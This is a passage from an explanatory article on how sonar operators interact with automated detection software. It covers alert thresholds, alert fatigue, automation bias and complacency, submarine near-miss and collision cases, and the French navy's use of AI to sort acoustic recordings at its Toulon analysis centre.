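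The strict setting can also cause delays. If four of its alerts arrive together, the fourth waits 12 minutes. The crew of the submarine that caught *Karen*'s net had known about the trawler for only nine minutes. After an alert is checked on a British submarine, anything worth reporting still has to pass through the sonar controller.

Some software adjusts its detection threshold as conditions change. The program that Hydro International describes uses constant false-alarm rate detection, which compares each part of the image with its surroundings. If the whole background gets louder, the threshold rises too, so the operator does not suddenly face hundreds of alerts. This works less well for sand waves, because each one stands out from the seabed around it much as a target would.

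A navy choosing an alert threshold should look at the busiest ten minutes as well as the average hour. The crew often needs help most in those ten minutes, because a crowded sea gives the officer of the watch more ships to avoid and the operator more sounds to tell apart.

### Alert fatigue

Frequent false alarms make people respond to alerts more slowly or ignore them, an effect known as alert fatigue or the cry-wolf effect. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* traces it to the "fail-safe" approach, in which designers set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing anything critical. Most of the alarms are then false, and operators lose trust in them.

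Alert fatigue can cancel the benefit of a loose threshold. In the invented example, if operators recognise 95% of the real targets that the strict setting flags, they and the software together find about 67% of all targets. The loose setting also finds about 67% if its many false alarms lead operators to dismiss just over a quarter of the real targets it flags. Operators then spend an extra three hours checking alerts without finding more targets. Dismissals on that scale are plausible. Participants who received alerts in Smith and colleagues' study rejected about 22% of correct cues, although some may have examined the object carefully and misjudged it.

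Researchers distinguish two ways of depending on an alerting system. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to act when an alert appears, and reliance as the tendency not to act when there is none. Sonar operators comply when they promptly check a coloured box, and rely on the software when they turn to other work because there are no boxes. In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance, because precision does not measure how much the aid has missed.

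Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people treat compliance and reliance separately. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that was hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid, and a second had a perfect one. A third had an aid that caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but caught only eight failures. The researchers told the students in advance which kind of error to expect.

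False alarms reduced compliance with the alerts. After a correct alert, students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect aid. Students with no aid took 0.91 seconds on the same trials, so the false-alarm-prone aid slowed people down. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its rare alerts in 0.37 seconds.

The false alarms also made students rely less on the aid's silence. Nothing was ever wrong when the false-alarm-prone aid was silent, so the students could have given the joystick their full attention. Instead they steered worse than the unaided group, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts may themselves be distracting, or that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and conclude that the whole system is unreliable. Students may also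 have looked at the gauge in advance to be ready for the next alert.

In a sonar room, this would mean that an aid that often gives false alarms slows operators down even between alerts. But the experiment compared two extreme aids. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded in nine trials out of ten, so its alerts were almost uninformative. The miss-prone aid was silent for four failures out of five, so students using it were close to working unaided. The experiment therefore does not show that a moderately strict threshold is better than a moderately loose one.

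Other evidence is mixed. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* found that a system with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, drivers ignored the warnings whether the system was more or less reliable. Some earlier simulator studies also found that compliance barely changed with the false-alarm rate.

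Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) ran the experiment closest to sonar, reported in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*. Seventy people, mostly students, looked for mines in sonar images of the seabed. The software drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. At one setting, it gave false alarms on 12% of the images without mines and missed 22% of the mines. At the other, it gave false alarms on 24% and missed 10%. The software's overall accuracy was the same at both settings, so little changed except the threshold.

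Participants trusted the looser setting no less, but they were worse at telling mines from the background when using it than in a later session without the software. Those who had not been told about the false-alarm rate also became more willing to report a mine when the software did. Knocton and colleagues thought novices might mistake false alarms for real mines, while experienced operators would be quicker to reject the false alarms.

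Half the images contained a mine, so 87% of the alerts were correct at the stricter setting and 79% at the looser one. If only one image in 1,000 contained a mine, about 0.6% and 0.4% of alerts would be correct at the same settings. Students have little reason to stop checking alerts when four in five are right. Even Dixon and colleagues' false-alarm-prone aid was right 56% of the time, far more often than either of the main settings in the invented example. Alert fatigue could therefore be much worse on a quiet patrol than in these experiments.

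### Ranked lists, graded alerts and other remedies

A ranked list has no fixed threshold. The software puts the highest-scoring items at the top, and the operator works down for as long as time allows. In the invented example, an operator with 23 minutes would get through about six items, roughly the same ones that the strict setting would flag. Ranking does not improve the detector, but it lets the operator check more items if the watch is quiet.

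The drawback of a ranked list is that operators may never check the items near the bottom. New items keep arriving during a live watch, and a faint submarine could stay below a succession of loud merchant ships. Ranking by danger as well as score would help, since a possible submarine deserves attention before a certain freighter. Operators also need a rule for when to stop. Smith and colleagues warn of "satisfaction of search", in which people stop searching because they have found one target. A list with an obvious target at the top could encourage that. A ranked list suits recorded data better than a live watch, because the items don't change while the analyst works through them.

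Graded alerts show how strong the evidence is. Suppose the display marks the strict setting's alerts as "strong" and the loose setting's additional ones as "weak". The operator would get about six strong alerts, of which 12% are real, and 45 weak ones, of which roughly one in 226 is real. The operator checks the strong alerts immediately and can leave the weak ones for a quiet period. If no quiet period comes, the weak alerts go unchecked, and the operator has checked only the alerts the strict setting would have shown, on a more cluttered screen.

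Wylie and Mackie's experiment gives some support for grading contacts. Operators rated each contact they reported as good, fair or marginal. In the first session, with pings that swept through a range of frequencies, 74% of the good contacts were real targets, compared with 58% of the fair ones and 48% of the marginal ones. However, two-thirds of the sequences had a target, so a marginal contact on a real patrol would be far less likely to be a submarine. In the survey of destroyer officers and operators, 83% thought that knowing how certain the sonar team was about a new contact would be very useful to the bridge in wartime, but 68% said that the bridge could not judge this accurately at the time.

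Software grades are harder to trust because, according to *Imaging sonar performance estimation*, most programs that recognise targets in sonar images cannot assess their own performance or indicate when people should disregard their results. A high score in murky data may mean less than a moderate score in clear data. Measuring the image's contrast, resolution and signal-to-noise ratio can help show when the data are outside the program's normal range. The number of grades and the cut-offs between them also matter. *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems* (Swanson, 2010) found that the placement of the cut-offs changed how graded alerts affected people's performance and learning in a target detection task. Adding an amber box to a display of red ones may therefore not help by itself.

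Grouping reduces repeated alerts without changing the threshold. If ten ships caused all 51 alerts at the loose setting, and the software combined the alerts from each ship, the operator would make ten checks instead of 51. The ten checks would take 40 minutes. Grouping suits the persistent false contacts that Wylie and Mackie describe, because the operator can identify a wreck or a rock once and then receive no more alerts about it.

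Grouping alerts is risky when the software cannot tell two sources apart. Passive sonar gives only a bearing, and *Karen* was at first hidden behind louder ships in almost the same direction. If the software assigned a new sound to an existing group, it might hide a contact that the operator needed to hear. The display should therefore let the operator open a group, and a change in the sound should trigger a new alert even if the bearing has not changed.

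Operators could also set the threshold themselves, since they know the weather, the local shipping and how busy they are. A crew expecting an attack may accept more false alarms than a crew on a routine passage. Some submarines already allow a version of this. TWZ mentions "manually designated" criteria for marking a sound, which the crew loads into the sonar computers in addition to the automatic ones.

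Meyer and Sheridan, in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, point out that control over a setting helps only if users have the relevant information and can adjust it correctly. In the experiments in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, participants adjusted a system that flagged faulty products, and they knew the probability of a fault and the payoff for each outcome. A sonar operator doesn't know the probability that a submarine is present or the payoff for each outcome. To distinguish a 70% hit rate from a 90% one with reasonable confidence, an operator would need to see how the software responded to about 25 targets. On most patrols, that would be possible only with simulated targets injected into the sonar data.

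Operators also see every false alarm they check but rarely learn of a miss, so experience alone will tend to push them towards a stricter setting. Their superiors may push the same way. One chief sonar technician told Wylie and Mackie that officers on the bridge responded to contacts with remarks such as "turn your gain down, and it will go away". Lowering the gain removed the contact only from the display.

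A sensible compromise would be to offer a few tested settings, each labelled with its expected alerts per hour and its miss rate for a given type of target. The operator could then choose one to suit the situation without first learning its effects from experience. The current setting should stay on the screen, particularly when the watch changes, because an operator who has just sat down cannot tell from the silence which setting applies. An hour without alerts is weaker evidence of an empty sea at a 70% hit rate than at 90%. In Knocton and colleagues' experiment, participants who knew the false-alarm rate trusted the software more, and their own readiness to report a mine varied less when the threshold changed.

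## When operators trust an alert too much or too little

Whatever threshold a navy chooses, operators must decide how much to trust the software. In the invented example, an alert at the strict setting raises the chance that an item is real from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8, and the absence of an alert lowers it to about 1 in 3,300. Operators with calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the software's reliability, would expect most of these alerts to be wrong but check them anyway. They would consider an unmarked streak unlikely to be a submarine but would not rule it out.

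### Automation bias, complacency and distrust

Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it. For example, an operator might report a merchant ship because the software labels the contact "merchant", even though the operator can hear a net dragging along the seabed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of earlier experiments, also counts errors of omission as automation bias. In these errors, people fail to act because the machine did not prompt them. A sonar operator makes this error by leaving a suspicious streak unreported because the software has not put a box around it.

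Complacency means checking an automated system too little because it usually works. For example, suppose an automatic tracker is following a ferry when a freighter crosses the same bearing, and the tracker switches to the freighter. The operator, busy with a new contact, doesn't check the track for ten minutes and keeps reporting the freighter's bearing as the ferry's.

The operator who heard the net gave that evidence too little weight, whereas the operator with the ferry never looked. More time for checking would help in the ferry case but might not help in the net case. Parasuraman and Manzey nevertheless think the two problems overlap, because attention is central to both. Someone can look at a display without taking in what it shows.

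Operators can also distrust an alert without good reason. A crew whose old software kept mistaking rain for ships may receive a much better version and still redo all of the software's work by hand. This is a mistake only if the new software would have helped, since ignoring a poor aid is sensible.

People also leave useful automation switched off out of habit rather than distrust. Roberts, Stanton and colleagues (2021), in *To utilize automation or not to utilize automation, that is the question*, studied the optronics mast, a partly automated system that has replaced the periscope on some modern submarines. They watched qualified submariners use it in a realistic simulator. Some teams used the automated functions far more than others, and the reluctant teams were used to the manual procedures for a physical periscope. New procedures written for the mast greatly reduced this disuse and made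 the teams more productive and accurate. Because the reluctance came from habit, assuring the teams that the mast was reliable might have helped much less.

Operators may also leave an aid unused because it takes too much effort to use. McFadden, Giesbrecht and Gula (1998), in *Use of an automatic tracker as a function of its reliability*, describe an experiment by Kirlik in which people had to fly a helicopter, monitor four others and sometimes type in commands. Kirlik expected them to switch on the autopilot while they typed, but nobody did. Switching it on usually took longer than completing a step of the typing task. A sonar alert that takes four clicks to open could go unused for the same reason.

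### The near miss of 2018

In the near miss between a British submarine and the ferry *Stena Superfast VII*, the submarine's crew believed a display that was wrong. At 12:43 a trainee at the periscope estimated the ferry was 9,000 to 10,000 yards away. By 12:47 the estimate was 6,000 yards, and the ferry was heading almost straight for the submarine. The navigating officer took over the periscope. The officer of the watch, who was on his first period at sea in that role, ordered a turn to port to get clear of the ferry's path, but it took the submarine towards the ferry.

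He thought the ferry was doing 15 knots. At that speed, it would have taken 12 minutes to cover 6,000 yards, but it was doing 21 knots. MAIB calculated that the two vessels, approaching each other, could close the distance in 6 minutes 40 seconds. A turn the other way would have given the crew about 12 minutes.

The officer of the watch told the commanding officer that he intended to go deep if the ferry came within 2,500 yards. But when the commanding officer cancelled the sonar team's emergency procedure, the display showed the ferry about 2,000 yards away, and he kept the submarine at periscope depth. The Navy later estimated that the ferry was only 800 to 1,000 yards away when its lookout saw the periscope, shortly before the ferry turned. A submarine needs about a minute to reach a safe depth. If the vessels had been meeting head-on, the displayed range and speeds would have left nearly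 three minutes before they met, but the actual range and speeds left little more than one.

The command system followed its rule of giving priority to periscope information and did not malfunction. The wrong ranges came from the watchkeeper, and machine learning was not involved. However, the system turned his estimates into a track with a course, speed and passing distance, which may have made them look more certain than they were.

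MAIB concluded that the command team was biased towards this safer-looking track and ignored signs that the ferry was closer, in both the sonar characteristics and the live periscope camera picture on a monitor in the control room. None of the three more experienced officers present went to the periscope to check. One of them, a trainer qualified to command a submarine, was on board partly to make sure the crew operated safely. He agreed with the commanding officer, and his silence probably reassured everyone else.

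Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. This case suggests one reason: three officers who look at the same track do not check it independently. The sonar team's conclusion was an independent check because it came from the ferry's steady bearing and did not depend on the periscope ranges.

Automation bias probably doesn't explain everything. The commanding officer may have trusted the navigating officer as much as the computer. A brief signal from the ferry's automatic identification system, which broadcasts a ship's position by radio, had also matched the displayed track. The trainers wanted the submarine at periscope depth for the afternoon's exercises, so diving would have wasted time. When the ferry turned to avoid the periscope, the command team thought it was returning to its planned route, an interpretation that fitted what they already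 believed.

The Royal Navy changed its training so that crews now complete a close-quarters procedure once they have started it. They can no longer cancel the sonar team's warning because a display looks reassuring. Some dives will be unnecessary, but losing a few minutes is far less serious than colliding with a ferry. The Navy also recommended using radar near known shipping lanes when operations allow. Radar measures range directly, and MAIB suggested that periscope watchkeepers could compare their estimates with it to learn how reliable those estimates are.

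### Why operators stop checking

Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Sonar operators turn to a new contact instead of checking the tracker because the contact will stay unclassified until they work on it, while the tracker will probably carry on correctly if they ignore it. If the tracker is right 99 times in 100, 99 checks in 100 find nothing wrong. Better software makes complacency worse in one respect, because each check becomes less likely to find an error.

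In July 2016, the submarine HMS *Ambush* collided with the merchant ship *Andreas* near Gibraltar, according to MAIB. *Ambush* was at periscope depth, and its control room team was monitoring *Andreas* but lost focus on it when a competing contact, a nearby yacht, distracted them. The team had also relied on out-of-date identification data to judge the ship's position. As in the *Karen* accident, the crew had already detected the other vessel. The collision does not prove complacency about automation, since the crew was raising the periscope only occasionally to avoid detection in the exercise.

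McFadden and colleagues measured something similar in a Canadian defence laboratory. Eight people, five of them military, tracked up to eight vessels. Every 40 seconds they received a table of new signals, some from the vessels and some from noise, and had to match the signals to the vessels. They could hand any vessel over to an automatic tracker and take it back at any time.

Without the tracker, participants kept track of 66% of the targets. The most reliable version of the tracker could correctly follow about 78% by itself, and participants and the tracker together kept track of 92%. But when two vessels passed close to each other, the tracker sometimes attached one vessel's signal to the other's marker.

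Four participants handed the tracker more vessels than it could reliably follow. When working by hand, they mixed up 4.8% of targets. With the most reliable tracker, their own mix-ups almost disappeared, but the tracker mixed up 4.3%, so the total hardly changed. The other four used the tracker more sparingly, and their total fell from 5.7% to 1.8%.

The heavy users had time to catch these errors. With the most reliable tracker, participants made their last move, on average, less than 20 seconds into each 40-second period. A mix-up often left a strange kink in the vessel's track and lowered a performance score on the screen. McFadden and colleagues concluded that participants were not monitoring the tracker adequately. The sparing users did better without the tracker, so the two groups may also have differed in skill. With only four people in each group, the experiment was too small to separate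 the effects of skill and strategy.

In a later talk in *Lessons Learned from Application of Software Agent and Decision Support Technologies*, McFadden played down complacency as the reason people missed tracker errors. They caught the fewest errors when they were busy searching for new targets. They knew how many targets there should be, so they could tell when one was missing, but had no such clue when a track jumped to the wrong vessel. McFadden thought the errors were simply hard to see.

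The disagreement is partly about the word "complacency", which Parasuraman and Manzey use for something close to neglecting a tracker because another task needs attention. But the remedies differ. If the errors are hard to see, telling operators to be more careful will do little, and designers should make the errors easier to notice. A sonar display could flag a track whenever the contact's sound or apparent speed changes abruptly.

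Some results from the same research programme support McFadden's explanation. In *Comparison of Performance on a Simulated Target Tracking Task*, McFadden and McManus used a version of the task in which software could detect targets as well as follow them. McFadden reports that in tests of automated detection and tracking, people did slightly better with a moderately reliable tracker and a low detection threshold than with other combinations. This tracker dropped targets more often, so participants had to look at those targets again and corrected errors that a steadier tracker would have carried forward.

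This extra checking took time, and participants did not choose it when they could adjust the settings themselves. Most picked a threshold that produced few false alarms and a tracker that rarely dropped a track. They preferred to leave routine tracks to the software and search for faint targets by hand. That division of work is reasonable, but it leaves nobody looking for tracks that have jumped.

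Simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, which Parasuraman and Manzey found in experts as well as beginners. An operator who works with a reliable tracker mostly sees it succeed, and may learn that checking it is a waste of time. Practice might work better if instructors planted tracker errors and told operators afterwards which ones they had missed. The evidence on automation bias is more discouraging, because neither training nor instructions prevented it in the studies that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed. A fixed procedure, like the Royal Navy's rule about completing the emergency drill, seems more promising than a warning to be sceptical.

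### How much of the task to automate

Designers can also change how much the operator has to do. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, recommending a decision and carrying it out. The degree of automation rises as software takes over later stages or does more of the work within a stage. In sonar, the stages might look like this:

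| Stage | What the software does | What the operator still does |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Filters and amplifies the sound | Searches the display for contacts |
| Analysis | Draws a box around a faint streak | Decides whether it is a vessel, and what kind |
| Recommendation | Suggests the label "trawler" | Accepts or rejects the label |
| Action | Enters "trawler" in the command system | Notices if the label is wrong |

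Griffiths and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that workload falls and routine performance improves as the degree of automation rises. But situation awareness tends to get worse, and people are slower or less accurate when the automation fails and they have to take over. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

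People are generally thought to know less about a situation when software has processed the information for them. An operator who classifies every contact by ear has already listened to each one, while an operator who relied on the software's label has to start listening when the label turns out to be wrong.

Griffiths and colleagues tested the trade-off with 204 students in simulated air traffic control. Over three half-hour sessions, the students had to keep aircraft from flying too close to each other. For half the students, the software highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same height on converging paths. The student then judged whether the pair would come too close and, if so, moved one of them. For the other half, the software moved the aircraft itself. Both versions dealt correctly with 24 of the 30 conflicts and missed the same six, which the students had to find and fix on their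 own.

The highlighting version works much like a sonar alert, and the six conflicts the software missed are like contacts with no box around them. Students with the highlighting version fixed these conflicts 12.1 seconds faster on average than students whose software moved the aircraft, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many they fixed.

The benefits of the higher degree of automation were harder to find. Students with that version reported somewhat less workload, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also raised fewer false alarms. This is partly because the highlighting also marked 18 near-misses, pairs that came close without breaking the rules, so no more than 57% of the highlighted pairs were real conflicts.

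Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, so they could not show that losing it caused the delay. Students with the highlighting version had also been resolving conflicts by hand throughout the sessions, so they may simply have been in better practice when the software missed one.

The 12-second figure can't be applied directly to a sonar room. A submarine doing 10 knots covers about 60 metres in that time, which would rarely matter. But sonar contacts usually develop over many minutes, so an operator could take much longer to notice a missed one. The students also met a failure every 15 minutes on average, which gave them good reason to stay watchful. An operator whose software fails once a month might take far longer to react.

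In *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?*, Tatasciore and colleagues (2022) studied the trade-off in a simulated submarine task. Participants watched contacts, classified them, marked the point at which each would pass closest, and dived when necessary. One group had no automation, a second received recommended classifications, and a third had software that classified the contacts itself. Late in the task, the software began to misclassify contacts.

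Both kinds of automation, software that recommended a classification and software that did the classifying, reduced workload. The recommendations improved classification, but participants who received them did worse at the tasks they still had to do by hand. Checking a recommendation takes time, as checking an alert does. Participants whose software did the classifying did not do worse at their other tasks. They also had no less situation awareness than the group without automation, which goes against the usual explanation of the lumberjack effect.

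Participants whose software classified the contacts were less likely to notice when it failed than those who received recommendations. Immediately after the failure, they also classified contacts less accurately than people who had worked by hand throughout. Their general ability to take over had not suffered, so the main problem was that they didn't realise they needed to.

In sonar, a wrong label can go unnoticed for a long time. In water as crowded as that around *Karen*, an error on any one contact would be easy to overlook. A navy could reasonably automate more where a failure is obvious, such as when a tracker drops a contact, and leave the decision to the operator where a failure would be hard to see.

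### Matching trust to reliability

Less trust in automation doesn't always seem to make operators safer. Griffiths and colleagues asked their students every three minutes to rate their workload, fatigue, engagement and trust in the automation from 1 to 10. When a student's trust was one point above their own average, they were 1.36 times more likely to fix the next conflict that the software missed. If that figure describes odds, as is usual for this kind of analysis, a student with a 70% chance of fixing a conflict at their average level of trust would have about a 76% chance when their trust was one point higher.

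In an earlier study, published in 2022, Griffiths and colleagues found evidence of the opposite, using only the software that moved aircraft itself. When students' trust rose above their own average, they were slower to fix missed conflicts, particularly if they were generally trusting people. For those students, each extra point of trust was associated with a delay of nearly ten seconds.

One finding concerns how many conflicts students fixed and the other how quickly they fixed them, so the two do not directly contradict each other. The new benefit of trust was significant with the highlighting software but not with the software that moved aircraft. However, the 2025 experiment included the same condition as the earlier one, with the same number of students, and the delay did not recur.

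Griffiths and colleagues suggest that rising trust may mean that a student has learned to predict what the software will do. A student who knows that it highlights pairs at the same height, for instance, might notice more readily when it misses one. A simpler explanation may be that low trust was partly a sign of being busy. Students did worse when their workload or fatigue was above their own average, and they may also have given the software lower trust ratings at those times. The analysis tested each rating separately, so it did not separate the effect of trust from that of workload or fatigue.

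Students who were more trusting than their classmates fixed neither more nor fewer of the missed conflicts, so this experiment gives a navy no reason to select sceptical operators. The workload result may be more useful. For each point that a student's workload rose above their own average, they were 1.75 times less likely to fix a missed conflict. Unusually busy operators are therefore less likely to correct software errors, however much they trust the software.

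How much people use automation is a poor guide to how well they have judged its reliability. In a second experiment, McFadden and colleagues gave 20 people a tracker that was 89% reliable in some sessions and 60% reliable in others. Seventeen of the 20 used it about equally in both. This may have been sensible rather than a sign of badly calibrated trust, because participants could pick up a lost vessel again without a penalty, so even a poor tracker saved some work. The same habit would be dangerous with software whose mistakes are serious or hard to see.

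Reliability can also depend on where the vessel is. McFadden and colleagues describe an experiment by Morris and others with an aid that identified targets on water. The aid was better than people in open water and worse in narrow channels. Most participants wanted to decide when to use it, although they did better when the task was allocated automatically. Sonar software could easily have the same weakness, for example if it was trained on recordings of the deep ocean and then used among trawlers near a coast. If operators were given one accuracy figure for all conditions, they would trust the software too much near the coast and too little in the open sea.

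Software might help by showing the reasons for an alert, such as the tones that led it to call a contact a trawler. In a review of research on such explanations, Australia's DST Group (2017) found that some of this information seemed to help operators, but too much could make them perform worse. The findings did not settle how much to show, or what type. A short reason that the operator can check by ear is probably a good start, because it gives them something to listen for without adding much to read during a busy watch.

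### Showing the cue first or asking for a judgment first

Williams, Couillard and Dugelay (2014), in *On Human Perception and Automatic Target Recognition*, look for ways to combine the skills of people and computers in recognising objects in sonar images. A display can show the software's result immediately or only after the operator has made a judgment, and this order affects how much the combination can achieve.

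Suppose an operator searching without help finds 70% of targets, and the software also flags 70%. If their misses are independent, together they will find 91%. But if the operator looks only at the boxes the software draws, and accepts 95% of the correct ones, they will find about 67%, slightly fewer than the operator would have found alone. The 91% figure is optimistic because operators and software both tend to miss the faintest targets, and combining their reports also combines their false alarms. Still, most of the possible gain depends on the operator continuing to search where there are no boxes.

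McFadden worried that operators who monitor an automated system may concentrate on what it has found and forget about what it has missed. Labels raise a similar problem. Mackie found that suggestions can change what even experienced operators report hearing. An operator who sees "merchant" before putting on the headphones may listen for a merchant ship.

Asking operators for their judgment before showing them the software's classification keeps the software from influencing them, and any disagreement then shows that the contact needs a second look. If the operator has entered "merchant" and the software labels the contact "trawler", at least one of them is wrong. If the operator had seen the software's label first, they might have agreed with it, and nobody would have known there was any doubt.

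Requiring operators to judge contacts before they see the software's alerts takes time. An operator can't examine 1,000 items before seeing which six the software has flagged, and withholding an urgent alert until the operator has searched the display could waste minutes that the crew needs. Operators can also be reluctant to revise a first judgment. In the 2018 near miss, the submarine's command team interpreted new evidence to fit a picture it had already accepted, and an operator who has just entered "merchant" may defend that answer when the software classifies the contact differently.

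None of the experiments described here compared the two orders directly, so the choice depends on indirect evidence. A sensible arrangement for a live watch would be to show the box at once, so the operator knows where to listen, but hold back the software's label until the operator has entered a classification. Urgent warnings, such as a possible collision, should appear in full immediately. Operators would also need regular periods of searching without boxes, or they would have no independent opinion about the unmarked parts of the display.

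McFadden found that most people use automation as much as they can unless it adds to their workload, and concluded that any attempt to involve them more must seem worthwhile in the short term. If operators must fill in a form for every freighter before they can see the software's answer, a busy operator will type "merchant" without listening. That would be less likely if operators had to give a first judgment only on contacts that could endanger the submarine or might be submarines themselves.

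## Sorting recordings for analysts ashore

Analysts ashore have more time than operators on watch to judge a contact before they see the software's answer. They can replay a recording and ask a colleague for a second opinion. But they now receive far more sound than they can listen to, and if software chooses which passages they examine, they may never hear the rest.

The head of the French navy's acoustic centre has described the work with and without software and given figures for both.

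### The golden ears of Toulon

Analysts nicknamed "golden ears" work at the Centre d'interprétation et de reconnaissance acoustique (CIRA) in the port of Toulon. They use the noise of a vessel's propulsion and equipment to work out what it is, where it is and how fast it is moving. In *La France face aux guerres d'aujourd'hui et de demain* (2025), a special issue of the armed forces ministry's magazine *Esprit défense*, the centre's commander, Vincent Magnan, says a crew can then follow or avoid the vessel. Golden ears aboard submarines analyse the sounds live, while those in Toulon study recordings sent by ships and aircraft.

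The centre also keeps an archive of recordings. According to Seawaves, one of the oldest dates from 1988, when the frigate *Tourville* took part in missions beyond the Arctic Circle to record Soviet submarines. Ursula Pacaud-Meindl, a pioneer of the work, made more than 1,100 acoustic measurements in her career, 734 of them of submarines. The navy awards a prize named after her to the crew that does the most to train in acoustic warfare and keep its qualifications current.

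Magnan told Defense News in May 2024 that in the 1990s and 2000s CIRA analysed recordings of about five minutes, each aimed at a particular threat. Presumably someone at sea had already decided that those minutes were worth recording. The centre now deals with recordings that cover forty days, roughly 11,500 times as long.

Each hour of recording also captures more vessels. In the early 2000s, a French sonar operator could detect vessels about 20 kilometres away and followed ten at once. By 2020, an operator could detect them more than 200 kilometres away and followed about a hundred. Magnan and Martial Lemoine, an acoustic intelligence expert, said in a talk listed in ENSTA Bretagne's *Abstract Book SERENADE2024* (2024) that the sea is getting noisier while sensors multiply and improve.

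CIRA collected about 1 terabyte of data in 2020 and 10 in 2024. A single-channel recording with 48,000 two-byte samples a second takes up about 8 gigabytes a day, so 10 terabytes could hold more than three years of sound. Sonar arrays have many hydrophones and may fill the space much faster. Magnan expects the total to reach 100 terabytes. Defense News gives the date as 2030, which implies growth of about 47% a year, while Ministère des Armées' *Defence AI* (2024) gives 2040, which implies about 15%. Training more analysts might help somewhat with the slower growth, but hardly with the faster.

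### Forty days of work, or about six

Magnan met executives from Preligens, a French AI company whose software French military intelligence was already using on satellite images, in October 2021. Their discussions led to the idea of doing something similar with sound. One common method is to turn recordings into spectrograms, pictures of how strong the sound is at each frequency over time, and train image-recognition software on these images.

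The software screens the whole recording and picks out signals that may matter, which an analyst then examines. By May 2024 the software could distinguish pleasure boats from commercial vessels and identify propulsion systems, propeller speed and the number of blades.

Magnan compared the two procedures on 12 days of sound recorded off Toulon. Two acoustic analysts, known as "golden ears", needed more than 40 working days to analyse it unaided. The Preligens demonstrator extracted the useful signals in four to five hours, and the human analysis then took five to six days. At these rates, a 40-day recording would take two analysts about 133 working days by hand and about 18 with the software.

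The ministry reports a higher figure, a time saving of nearly 98% based on initial feedback, but does not explain the calculation. Going from 40 days to about six saves roughly 85%. If two analysts did the original work and only one did the later analysis, the saving in labour would be about 93%. Replacing 40 seven-hour days with five hours of computing would save about 98%, so the ministry may have counted only the screening and left out the days of analysis that follow it.

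Even 85% would be a large saving. But the software makes the analysis only about seven times faster, so if the volume of recordings grows tenfold and the share worth examining stays the same, the analysts will have more work than they did before they had the software.

Magnan presented his figures at a press briefing on 16 May 2024. According to the notice from the Ministère des Armées (2024), the other speaker on the subject was Julian Le Deunf, an AI expert at the defence procurement agency. Both men represented the customer, and neither was an outside evaluator. They reported how long each method took but not how many vessels each one found, so their figures don't show whether the faster method missed more vessels.

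CIRA may already have the material for a better comparison, since its analysts and the software reviewed the same 12 days of recordings. Any vessel that the analysts found and the software did not mark would count as a miss. The result would apply only to one stretch of water near a large naval base, and the software could do better or worse in the open Atlantic.

### What became of the 2025 deployment

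In May 2024 the navy planned to test the software aboard submarines by the end of the year and deploy it in 2025. By January 2025 Magnan was telling Esprit défense that the project was still in development and that operational use was a goal for the next few years. He wanted the software eventually to serve submarines, frigates, patrol aircraft, underwater drones and the analysis centres ashore.

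Accounts differ even on whether the Toulon centre was already using AI. Defense News wrote in May 2024 that the centre was using it to filter signals, and the ministry also described this in the present tense that November. But in January 2025, Magnan said AI would soon help the analysts. The centre may have been trying out a demonstrator without relying on it for daily work.

Software is harder to install in a submarine than in an office. Ashore it can read a stored file, but Le Deunf wanted to connect the model directly to a live sensor, which means fitting it into a sonar system that another company built. Bertrand Rondepierre, who runs the ministry's defence AI agency, told members of parliament on 29 January 2025 that putting algorithms into a submarine or an aircraft requires AI companies, the large defence contractors and the state to work together (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu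 Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées*, 2025). He expected to be able to discuss the first concrete cases in a few months.

The French navy's AI plan, *Stratégie d’Intelligence Artificielle pour la Guerre Navale* (July 2025), aims to have AI on combat units by 2030, a target that covers much more than sonar. Theatrum Belli's *Dix ruptures technologiques pour préparer la marine française à la guerre*, written after August 2025, reports that the navy has tested CIRA's tool on submarines, but describes the benefits as still to come. The tool has therefore probably been used at sea. None of these accounts describes a crew using it routinely, and the deployment planned for 2025 seems to have been delayed.

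Preligens has since become Safran.AI. *French Space Industry Capabilities* (2025), a directory from the French space agency CNES, describes the company's business as the automated analysis of geospatial intelligence, so underwater sound may be a sideline.

### Which work to hand over

Magnan would have the software handle what he calls the standard part of the signal, which he considers almost useless, and leave the rest to his analysts. He also wants to combine sound with satellite, radar and visual information. Magnan commands the centre, and the analysts who do the listening might divide the work differently.

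Naval Group, which builds France's submarines, describes a similar tool for use on board. One of its data scientists, identified only as Alexandre, designs the algorithm, which sorts sounds from the most dangerous to the harmless. He wants it to relieve crews of repetitive tasks and to handle tasks that are "risk-free and reliable", without replacing people completely. The company sells the tool, so it has an interest in reassuring the crews who will use it. Still, sorting sounds by danger keeps all of them on the list, whereas the filter Magnan describes removes most of them from the analyst's workload.

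People would still identify the hardest sounds. AASSDN's *SNA type Suffren* (2025), an article from an association of French special services veterans, describes the golden ears as still essential because AI cannot yet replace the human ear in identifying a quiet submarine. This is a good reason to keep analysts, but the procedure has a weakness, because an analyst can identify the submarine only if the software has marked that passage of the recording. The software therefore has to mark sounds that need a human listener, even when it can't identify them.

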